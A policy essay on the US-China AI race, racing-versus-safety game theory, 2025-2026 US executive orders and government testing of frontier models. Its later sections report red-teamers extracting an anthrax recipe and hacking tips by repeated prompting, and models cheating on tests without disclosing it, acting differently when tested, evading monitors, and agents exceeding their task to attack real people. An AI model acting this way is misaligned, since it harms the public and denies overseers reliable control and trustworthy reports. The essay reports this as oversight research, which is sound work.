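Adoption also varies widely between industries. American companies are strong in software, but China leads the world in installing industrial robots and has some factories that run around the clock without workers, according to Kahl and Mitre. If AI raises productivity mostly through software and services, the United States benefits. If the largest gains come in manufacturing, which an army also depends on in a long war, China could gain more even with slightly weaker models. Its government has also made adoption a central aim.

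### Why AI might not spread like electricity

A developer can deliver a new model to all its customers overnight, over networks and computers they already have, whereas someone had to build, ship and wire in every electric motor. On September 1, 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok* that the department was adding ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, less than a year after it opened the platform. Access is only the first step in adoption, but that step alone took decades with electricity.

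AI models can also do some of the work of adopting AI, such as writing the software that connects old databases, cleaning up records and teaching staff how to use a new system. The US Army took less than three months to develop a chatbot that guides recruiters through its rules. AI's ability to do this work challenges Ding's theory, because he thinks the supply of engineers limits diffusion. If AI does much of the engineering, a country with few engineers could adopt it quickly, and the country with the best models might adopt it fastest.

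In terms of Amdahl's law, AI that helps with its own adoption raises p, the share of a job that AI does. When p reaches 95 percent, making AI eight times as fast as people instead of four makes the whole job 5.9 times as fast instead of 3.5, so better models are worth a great deal. Kapoor and his colleagues use the term "technological determinists" for people who expect superintelligence to remove such limits. The two groups disagree largely about how soon p will get that high.

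Part of what keeps p down is resistance from officials who want to keep their authority. The captains who resisted radio had electricians, and better equipment would not have changed their minds. An AI that takes over decisions would probably meet more resistance than radio did. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but this resistance is still a real obstacle.

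The strongest reply to Ding is that a single discovery can matter without being widely used. An agency that can break an important code doesn't need millions of people to use the method. In 1917 British codebreakers read a German telegram that proposed an alliance with Mexico, and its publication helped bring the United States into the war. Ding and Dafoe themselves describe this as arguably the most powerful demonstration of how electricity shaped the conflict. A small group did the work, long before most of the British economy had electrified. Ding's theory can still be right about productivity over several decades, but a government could win or lose a war in the meantime.

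### Uses that need the best model

China's best models trail America's by four to eight months, so they are already better than the American models of a year ago. Both countries therefore have a model for any use where a year-old one is good enough, and open-weight models give most other countries one too. In those uses, the advantage goes to whoever has better data, more computing power and skilled staff. A lead in models matters for jobs that older models cannot do, or cannot do well enough against an opponent with a newer one.

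| Use | Is a year-old model enough? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reports, translation, advice on rules | Usually | Slightly better text rarely changes a decision |
| Sorting images and intercepted messages | Often | Data, speed and low error rates matter more than the hardest cases |
| Drones cut off from any network | Yes | They can carry only small models |
| Checking one's own software for flaws | Only against weaker attackers | An attacker with a better model may find what the older one missed |
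| Breaking into well-defended networks | Rarely | One new flaw can be enough, and defenders repair the easy ones |
| Breaking encryption | No | The value lies in finding what nobody else has found |
| Research on better AI | No | A better model helps to build the next one |

Computing power can sometimes make up for an older model. Suppose a new model finds a way into a network in 40 percent of attempts and an older one in 2 percent. If the attempts are independent, the older model has about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.98²⁵) of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. A spy agency with enough chips might accept that, as long as it can tell which attempt worked and the victim doesn't notice the failures. If the older model succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, the agency would need about 5,000 attempts for the same chance. The best model matters most for problems like that, and for those an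 older model would never solve.

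## Does competition lead governments to want less oversight or more?

A government that fears losing to a rival in AI has a reason to dislike rules, because any time a developer spends on tests or paperwork seems to help the rival. With an American lead of four to eight months, a 90-day review that delayed each new model would use up more than a third of the lead, and perhaps three quarters.

But the same fear can make officials want to know more. A company in their own country might build a model that can break into government networks, and officials might first hear of it from the company's announcement. Foreign spies might steal the weights of a model that nobody in government had thought to protect. Officials who have never tested a frontier model also can't tell how worried to be when a rival builds a similar one.

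Competition therefore makes it more harmful to delay a model and more dangerous not to understand it. A government can address both concerns by testing one model while the developer works on the next. The concerns conflict when a test finds something alarming and someone has to decide whether to hold the model back.

### Why racing developers cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the pressure to cut safety when n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't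 care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

A team that cuts safety is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Armstrong and his colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can gain by changing its safety level alone. If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, they all choose the safety level s = μ/(en), where μ is the importance of capability relative to safety, e is the enmity between teams, and n is the number of teams. If μ is at least en, they choose complete safety (s = 1). Two bitter enemies (e = 1) with μ = 1 each choose 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster.

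If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk. If every team knows all the capabilities, the best team always wins, but it has to cut safety enough to deter the second-best team from taking even bigger risks to overtake it. It chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, again up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 accepts a 70 percent risk of disaster, while one with a lead of 1 chooses complete safety.

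The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Highest possible capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Lower enmity, fewer teams and a larger role for skill all reduce the risk in these examples. Surprisingly, the risk is always lowest when nobody knows anything. Knowledge gives weak teams a reason to gamble and a leader with a close rival a reason to hurry.

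This model of the race gives governments more reason to think twice about publishing rankings than to stop testing. If testers publish an estimate that Chinese AI models are four months behind, both sides learn that the race is close, which is when the leading team in the model cuts safety most. Tests of how dangerous an AI system is might make some real developers more careful by showing them how much risk they add by dropping a precaution, which teams in the model already know exactly. The model is also limited in having only one winner and one moment of danger.

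### Is the trade worth making?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) challenges the national security case for dropping safety rules, which supporters consider their strongest. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up oversight now in order to win and plans to write the rules afterwards. He argues that this makes sense only if a burst of unregulated speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first brings more security than hasty development takes away.

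Abiri cites Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on AI models' answers, as evidence against a lasting American lead. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one there shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Estimates that put the lead at months also suggest that the United States has to keep renewing it. A short lead can still be valuable, as the repairs made with Mythos Preview showed.

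Abiri is less convincing on whether rules slow developers down. He notes that the typical American review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, and that a British scheme for testing financial products under supervision cut approval times by 40 percent. Both examples compare good regulation with slower regulation, but an AI developer that can now release a model with no review would gain nothing from a quicker one. Abiri also reports that Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. He uses this to show that China regulates AI too, but six months is about as long as the entire American lead. Regulators later cleared most leading Chinese models within weeks, which supports his broader point that a rule's design matters a great deal.

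His third objection is the strongest. If a country's developers build dangerous abilities without safeguards, rivals and criminals may soon have the same abilities through theft, copying or open release. Some rules even protect a country's lead. A requirement to secure model weights takes developers time and money to meet, but it also blocks the fastest way for a rival to catch up.

Abiri thinks the policy survives because companies like freedom from oversight and politicians like simple stories. He also blames zero-sum bias, the tendency to assume that one side's gain must be another's loss. His title plays on the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction because he expects each country's pursuit of advantage to leave all of them more vulnerable.

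### A game between two states

Abiri's third objection depends on how likely and how bad a disaster would be. A simple game shows how much these matter. Two states each choose to race or to be careful. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, while a racer beats a careful rival 70 percent of the time. The winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0. The winner causes a disaster with probability 20 percent if it raced and 5 percent if it was careful. A disaster destroys the prize, and each state loses a further fixed amount.

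Suppose a disaster lowers each state's payoff by 50. A state that races alone wins without a disaster 56 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.8). The chance that either side causes a disaster is 15.5 percent (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.05). The racing state's average payoff is therefore 56 − 7.75, or 48.25. The other payoffs follow the same way.

| Choices | Disaster costs each state 50 | Disaster costs each state 100 |
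|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 45 each | 42.5 each |
| One races alone | Racer 48.25, careful rival 20.75 | Racer 40.5, careful rival 13 |
| Both race | 30 each | 20 each |

If the loss from a disaster is 50, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 48.25 instead of 45 against a careful rival, and 30 instead of 20.75 against one that races. Both states therefore race and get 30, although both would have got 45 by being careful. If the loss is 100, a state with a careful rival does better by being careful too, with a payoff of 42.5 instead of 40.5. Two states that trust each other to be careful then have no reason to race, but a state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing.

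If the harm from a disaster is set at 100 points, being careful is a state's better choice only if it is at least 78 percent sure that its rival will be careful too. The threshold is high because a state loses 7 points by wrongly trusting a rival that races, but only 2 by wrongly racing against a careful one. For care to be the better choice whatever the rival did, the harm would have to be about 256 points, more than two and a half times the value of winning.

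Evidence about danger can therefore change what a selfish state wants. Even if the loss from a disaster is only 50, racing alone stops being worthwhile once the chance that a racing winner causes one rises from 20 percent to a little over 23. Alarming test results could plausibly raise an estimate that much. Reassuring results would strengthen the case for racing, so a government can't count on tests to make it or its rival more cautious.

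Doubts about whether the winner takes everything have a similar effect. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game, suppose a disaster is worth −50 to each state, but the loser still gets 50 if there is no disaster, perhaps because its nuclear weapons protect it. A state that races alone then gets 62.5, while two careful states get 68.75 each, and a state needs to be only about 17 percent sure that its rival will be careful for care to be the better choice. Armstrong and his colleagues would call this smaller gap between winning and losing lower enmity. Politicians who insist that the winner takes everything make racing look more rational than it may be.

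The game leaves out a lot. Governments don't directly choose how carefully companies work, and neither government can easily see what the other has chosen. The two may also disagree about the odds. If American testers find a danger and keep it secret, only American incentives change, but sharing the finding might reveal how capable the American model is. In reality there are more than two players and many rounds, so states have a chance to reward restraint and punish cheating, but also many chances to cause a disaster.

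### Understanding as a way to lead

Some people who want the United States to dominate AI support more oversight for that reason. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, May 13, 2026) argues that companies and armed forces will be slow to adopt the most powerful models until they trust them to work reliably. Research into how models work, and better tests, should therefore speed up adoption. If wide use matters as much as Ding thinks, the country that understands its models best could gain more than one that merely builds them first.

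Frazier and Rozenshtein also worry that developers may not disclose what their internal models can do. They propose a confidential quarterly survey of the leading companies under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president collect information about American industry. The same law could protect companies from antitrust lawsuits if they agreed not to release models with certain abilities. Frazier and Rozenshtein also call for more public research. Private companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every dollar the government puts into its programme to give researchers computing power.

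The adoption argument is only partly right. The Pentagon's wartime use of Claude suggests that a government in a hurry will use a model it doesn't fully understand. The Pentagon's slow approval of ChatGPT shows that tests can delay adoption. The argument about surprise is better, since METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic depended partly on models that outsiders hadn't seen.

### Speed first in 2025

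In 2025 the American government reduced oversight of AI for fear that it would slow American companies down. In January Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The White House called the order's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership, as Abiri recounts. On January 27, a week after DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the order had held American companies back without regard to whether China would do the same. "Obviously not," he added. But China had introduced binding rules for generative AI in 2023.

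In Paris on February 11, Vice President Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. In May, Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" and said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not burden developers with European-style rules. That month, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it never became law.

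Companies made much the same case. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI warned that state rules could undermine national security. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also to build up its ability to assess powerful AI systems. In its July plan, the administration promised less regulation but also told CAISI to keep testing models for national security risks, so even in 2025 the White House wanted some information about those risks.

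### The turn of spring 2026

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the White House drafted an order inviting companies to share new models with the government before releasing them. Some officials went further in public and compared the planned system to the agency that approves medicines, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump invited AI executives to a signing ceremony on May 21 but called it off.

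Trump delayed an executive order on AI, saying that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he told reporters (Mitchell, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*, 2026). But a source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation", and called the order "just something doomers wanted", meaning people who expect AI to end in catastrophe (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026).

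Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had called Trump to object to the order, and that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Musk publicly denied pressing the White House to drop the order, according to PYMNTS. The industry was divided, though. OpenAI supported the order, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor, while the opponents found allies among the president's economic advisers and the vice president's staff.

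On June 2, twelve days after the postponement, Trump signed a nearly identical order. The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a powerful model before its developer gave it to other trusted partners. The final order kept most of the access the White House wanted but cut this period to 30 days. Like the draft, it ruled out compulsory licensing. A 30-day delay would use up at most a quarter of a four-month lead, even if the developer did nothing else in the meantime.

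### What caused the turn?

Cyber risk best explains the draft order. It came soon after Mythos Preview, and Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) traced it to fears that such models could threaten national security and the economy. Its contents also fit this explanation, since they are mainly about finding software flaws, protecting government systems and measuring how well models can hack. A White House worried about AI in general would probably have said more about biological weapons, and one mainly worried about voters might have started with jobs, children or electricity bills.

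Public opinion probably made the turn easier. Mundo Now's *Trump Rejects Slowing AI Development Despite Growing Warnings* (2026) cites an NBC News poll in which 70 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and Fortune reported that much of Trump's movement favoured regulation. But Trump still shelved the order in May, and in September, less than two months before the midterm elections, he rejected calls for a slowdown. He would have been more likely to agree to one then if voters' worries had been driving the policy.

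Lobbying explains the postponement better than it explains the turn toward oversight, since the best-known lobbyists wanted no order at all. They may have won the shorter access period, but they did not stop the order, perhaps because their complaints about delay did not remove the danger of hacking.

A wish for control is harder to rule out. Lennett reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order a victory for the "military-industrial complex" and said its voluntary character was a fiction. Thierer warned that officials could use such open-ended orders to influence much more than security, including what models may say. The government did block foreign access to two Anthropic models later that month. But officials accepted 30 days instead of 90 and ruled out licensing, which they would be unlikely to do if they mainly wanted control. Early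 access lets the government defend its networks, plan its own cyber operations and gain leverage over a company, so officials may have wanted it for different reasons.

### The slowdown debate of September 2026

The June order asked companies to reveal more but not to slow down. Some companies were already considering slowing down. On June 4, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said AI development had a gas pedal but no brake pedal (Quartz, 2026). He and a colleague argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development.

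On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). In 2023 he had told Congress that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries. By September 2026 he was more worried about AI's growing role in building its successors and about the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks outside their assigned task. He warned that within six to 12 months, agents that escaped human control could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

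Amodei first wanted evaluators with employee-like access inside every leading company, then common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally talks with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. But he also insisted that China must not overtake the United States, and wanted tighter controls on chips and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

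He needed that condition because the American lead is about six months, and the United States would lose that much if its developers worked at half speed for a year while Chinese developers carried on as before. Chinese developers might also slow down if they had fewer chips and fewer new American models to learn from, but nobody knows by how much. An American slowdown long enough to satisfy Amodei would therefore need either controls that work unusually well or an agreement with China.

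Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all supported Amodei, but Trump did not. In Ireland on September 13, he conceded that the government could "put guardrails" on AI, but said that unnamed "negative forces" were raising things that wouldn't happen, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He prioritized keeping America's lead over China. The next day he told a conference by telephone, "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

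In terms of the two-state game, Amodei and Trump mostly disagreed about the chance of disaster. A president who thinks a disaster won't happen should race, whatever China does. Amodei had offered evidence, but the White House distrusted its source. Sacks accused him of "regulatory capture", meaning that he was trying to get rules that protect established companies from newer rivals. The suspicion had some basis, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and already had one of the best models. But the people who dismissed the danger also had interests. The telephone call was with Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells more chips if nobody slows down. An independent tester with access to the models would have been more persuasive than either side.

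Sacks also told the companies that they could slow down without anyone's permission. OpenAI had paused some training for about two weeks in August. A longer pause is much harder for one company alone, because its customers can go to a competitor. An agreement between competitors might break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. That gave him a reason to ask for it even if his company was willing to slow down.

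The September debate ended with six technology executives signing a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Without an agreement that each side can verify, neither government has much reason to be 78 percent sure that the other will be careful, even if both come to believe that a disaster would be as bad as winning would be good.

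## How do governments find out what the newest models can do?

A government can't judge how careful to be with AI, or what to fear from a rival, unless it knows what the newest models can do. A state that wants to stay ahead has five main questions:

- What can its own companies' models do, including the ones still in development?
- What can rivals' models do?
- Do the safeguards against misuse work?
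- Could a foreign state steal the weights?
- How fast is progress, and is it speeding up?

Testers can measure a model's abilities and safeguards by running it. They can do the same with a rival's open-weight model, but a government needs spies to learn about a model that a foreign army keeps to itself. Testing a model also doesn't show how secure its weights are, because that depends on the developer's buildings, networks and staff. Only the developer has good records of how quickly its own research is moving.

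### Testing by agreement

CAISI can test American models before release only if the developers agree. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 and later renegotiated the terms to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI joined them on May 5, 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

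Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. When a model with its usual safeguards refuses to write an exploit, testers can't tell whether it could have written one. Thieves who stole the weights could also remove the safeguards, so testing a version without them shows what the thieves could do with the model.

Testers attack the ordinary version to find out whether its safeguards hold. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how UK AISI staff asked a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it reports these to the companies, which try to fix them.

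CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where officials can use material too sensitive to show a company. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they advise CAISI through the TRAINS Taskforce.

CAISI also helps write new tests. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI, about processes that could serve useful or harmful purposes. By then the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best got about 67 percent of the questions right. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

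### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

In June 2026 Trump shifted the leading role in testing to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Section 3 of his order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave them 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers.

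Clause (a) covers the benchmark, which measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting CISA and the White House's cyber and science advisers. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company isn't guaranteed to see its own results.

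Clause (b) lets a developer that chooses to take part ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The government must protect the company's secrets in the meantime, including against its own insiders. The order doesn't specify whether access means a connection to the developer's servers or a copy of the weights, which would give foreign spies a second place to steal from.

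The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If the public gets it two months after the partners, the government could have had it for three months by then.

Clause (b) also invites developers to choose the trusted partners together with the government. Anthropic had picked its own partners for Project Glasswing. The order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate, which suggests the kind of partner officials had in mind. The order doesn't provide for disagreements between the company and the government.

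Under clause (c), the section does not authorize a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but the government keeps its powers under other laws. By the end of the month, officials had used export controls to keep foreigners from using two Anthropic models.

The final order cut the draft's 90 days of access to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, so the final figure looks like a compromise that favoured the companies. Nobody has published a technical reason for choosing 30. The only other notable change BGR found was that the Commerce Secretary now stood between the security agencies and the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. BGR's Sean Cooksey, formerly counsel to Vice President Vance, thought David Sacks had succeeded in delaying the order but had "lost the war".

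The order does not mention CAISI. A week after Trump signed it, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises that story, adds that some people in the administration thought the order gave work that CAISI was already doing to a new group.

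### The framework that stayed unpublished

The agencies met their August 1 deadline. Two days later the White House announced that the framework was finished but would not say what was in it, which companies had seen it or when they would start using it. The benchmark and the threshold are classified. The White House also withheld the framework itself, although Constantin (2026) points out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it is not classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

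By September 3, federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the secrecy of the White House framework for testing AI models (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). A week later the framework was still hidden (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders could not tell which models it covers, who may read it, or whether a participating company can still show its model to a foreign government. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That may be too strong, since companies can legally ignore the scheme, but outsiders cannot check how free they are to do so in practice.

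### Small teams and hard statistics

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, UK AISI, gets, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for this year at about $15 million, including a loan, which is a little over a sixth of UK AISI's. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI's budget is between $80 million and $90 million. Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. UK AISI had roughly 100 people in May, so CAISI probably has about 30.

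CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that month that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give CAISI $20 million a year, thinks it needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

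Showing that a model can't do something is expensive because it takes many attempts. If a model fails 25 independent attempts in a row, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that its success rate is below about 11 percent. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the tester needs about 3,000 failures in a row. At $2,000 per attempt, about what Anthropic spent on each of the Windows exploits that Mythos Preview built, those attempts would cost $6 million, more than half of CAISI's regular budget, unless the developer supplied the computing power. A hostile state with a large data centre could afford to keep trying, and might succeed with a model that a small team had reported to be harmless.

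Tests also become too easy. In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and two new models then exceeded that trend. The longest task in the test set would take a human expert 12 hours. At the February rate, a model that could reliably do three-hour tasks would be able to do 12-hour tasks in a little over nine months. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the institute limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) to keep results comparable, and that without the limit models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a result. Testers can run existing tests within the 30 days that the order allows, but might struggle to write harder ones in that time.

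### Models that the order may never reach

The NSA's threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model could greatly help someone make a biological weapon, or help researchers build its successor, without being covered. Most general-purpose models that are very good at one of these tasks will also be good at hacking, so the gap may be small for now, but the threshold could miss a specialised biology model. CAISI's chemistry work addresses part of this gap independently of the order.

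Models that companies use only internally are a bigger problem. The 30 days are counted back from a planned release, so they can't be applied to a model that the developer never plans to release. The developer could still ask whether the model is covered, since clause (b) includes models under development, but it isn't required to.

UK AISI raised the same problem in its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (November 29, 2026). According to a summary by Inc. Russia, governments risk learning about new abilities late because companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. Company figures cited in the letter show that, on an average day, each OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents doing the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work, up from about half a day at the start of the year.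 UK AISI acknowledged that much of this evidence is the developers' own estimates.

The day before, Burnham had telephoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to ask what they were seeing in their research and how worried they were about its pace, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Even the government with the best-funded testers described here still has to get some of its information from the companies it wants to check.

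Governments don't know much about how secure model weights are either, at least in public. On December 4 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level three on the five-level security scale. The report cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not confirm it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If it is right, the companies have improved little since 2025, when they were thought to be at level two or three, while their models have become much more valuable to steal.

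### When the model knows it is being tested

The assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere is becoming less safe. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), OpenAI wrote on December 3 that stronger models notice signs of an artificial environment and adjust their behaviour. In one OpenAI study, the models most inclined to reason about being tested obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. A government would worry more about the opposite case, in which a model behaves well only when it suspects that someone is checking.

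Test scores can also be too high because models cheat. UK AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to complete tasks by unauthorised means. A model that finds the answer file instead of breaking into the network gets a high score for an ability it may not have. When asked, models did not reliably disclose the cheating, and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

Testers can catch some of this by monitoring. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The monitor is often a second AI model that reads the first model's actions and reasoning text. The reasoning text is especially useful because a model may write down a plan before carrying it out.

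On December 2, 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Recent models told to escape from weak simulated test environments also evaded a monitor more often when it could see only their actions. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of the properties monitors rely on are weakening faster than the institute expected. The institute made these measurements in its own pre-release tests, so they don't depend on companies' claims. The findings matter to any state that uses frontier models, because it would need the same monitoring methods to catch a model misbehaving inside a ministry.

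Testing the newest models has itself become dangerous. In August UK AISI reported that, during one of its hacking tests, AI agents with internet access had gone well beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring, and could not resume most of its testing until around October 1 (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Britain was therefore unable to run the tests it most needed for several weeks, while new models were arriving quickly.

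### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators have gained access that CAISI's published agreements don't describe. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had much the same access as employees. The company compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks. In mid-November, OpenAI announced a similar scheme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope.

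| Evaluator | What it can see | Who decides what becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Models before release, often with reduced safeguards | The administration |
| NSA and partner agencies | Covered models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them | The government, which keeps the benchmark classified |
| METR at Anthropic | Unreleased models and internal data | METR, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
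| Four assessors at OpenAI | Whatever falls within the agreed scope | The assessors, but OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays |

Someone inside a company can learn things that no test of a finished model would reveal, such as how much of the company's research AI is doing. METR relied on that kind of access to estimate how much AI had accelerated research at Anthropic, though the company later made heavy redactions. A government examiner with a security clearance could read the redacted evidence without publishing it, so the company would have less reason to withhold it for fear of helping competitors.

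The comparison with bank examiners also makes the arrangement look better than it is. Bank examiners work for the state and have a legal right to inspect banks, but METR has no such right over AI companies. The Associated Press points out that the companies can limit evaluators' access and stop using them. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic called on December 4 for independent evaluators to get access to developers' internal systems, so at least one leading company wants its competitors to accept the same scrutiny.

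### How much should stay secret?

Governments have good reasons to keep their tests secret. Once test questions circulate, models may learn them, and the scores no longer show much about what the models can do. Scale's Max Fenkell gives this as a reason for governments to have their own tests. A developer that knew the NSA's threshold could tune a model to score just below it. A detailed report on an American model could also show criminals which attacks to try and foreign spies which company to steal from. The administration had such dangers in mind when it silenced CAISI, according to Gizmodo's account, which mentions cyberattacks and biological weapons.

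These reasons apply much less to the framework, which presumably sets out procedures. The White House chose not to classify it, which suggests that officials saw little danger in its contents. Secrecy has also had a commercial effect. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the government to publish the framework, and that developers of open models were largely left out of the preview. Leaving them out is odd because an open-weight release can't be undone, which gives the government more reason to see those models early.

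Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments. The centres' staff already do secret work for the government and don't depend on the AI companies for money. The paper also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. Both changes would leave the benchmark classified, so they answer the main objection to secrecy without revealing much. An extra check would take time, though, and the agencies have only 30 days.

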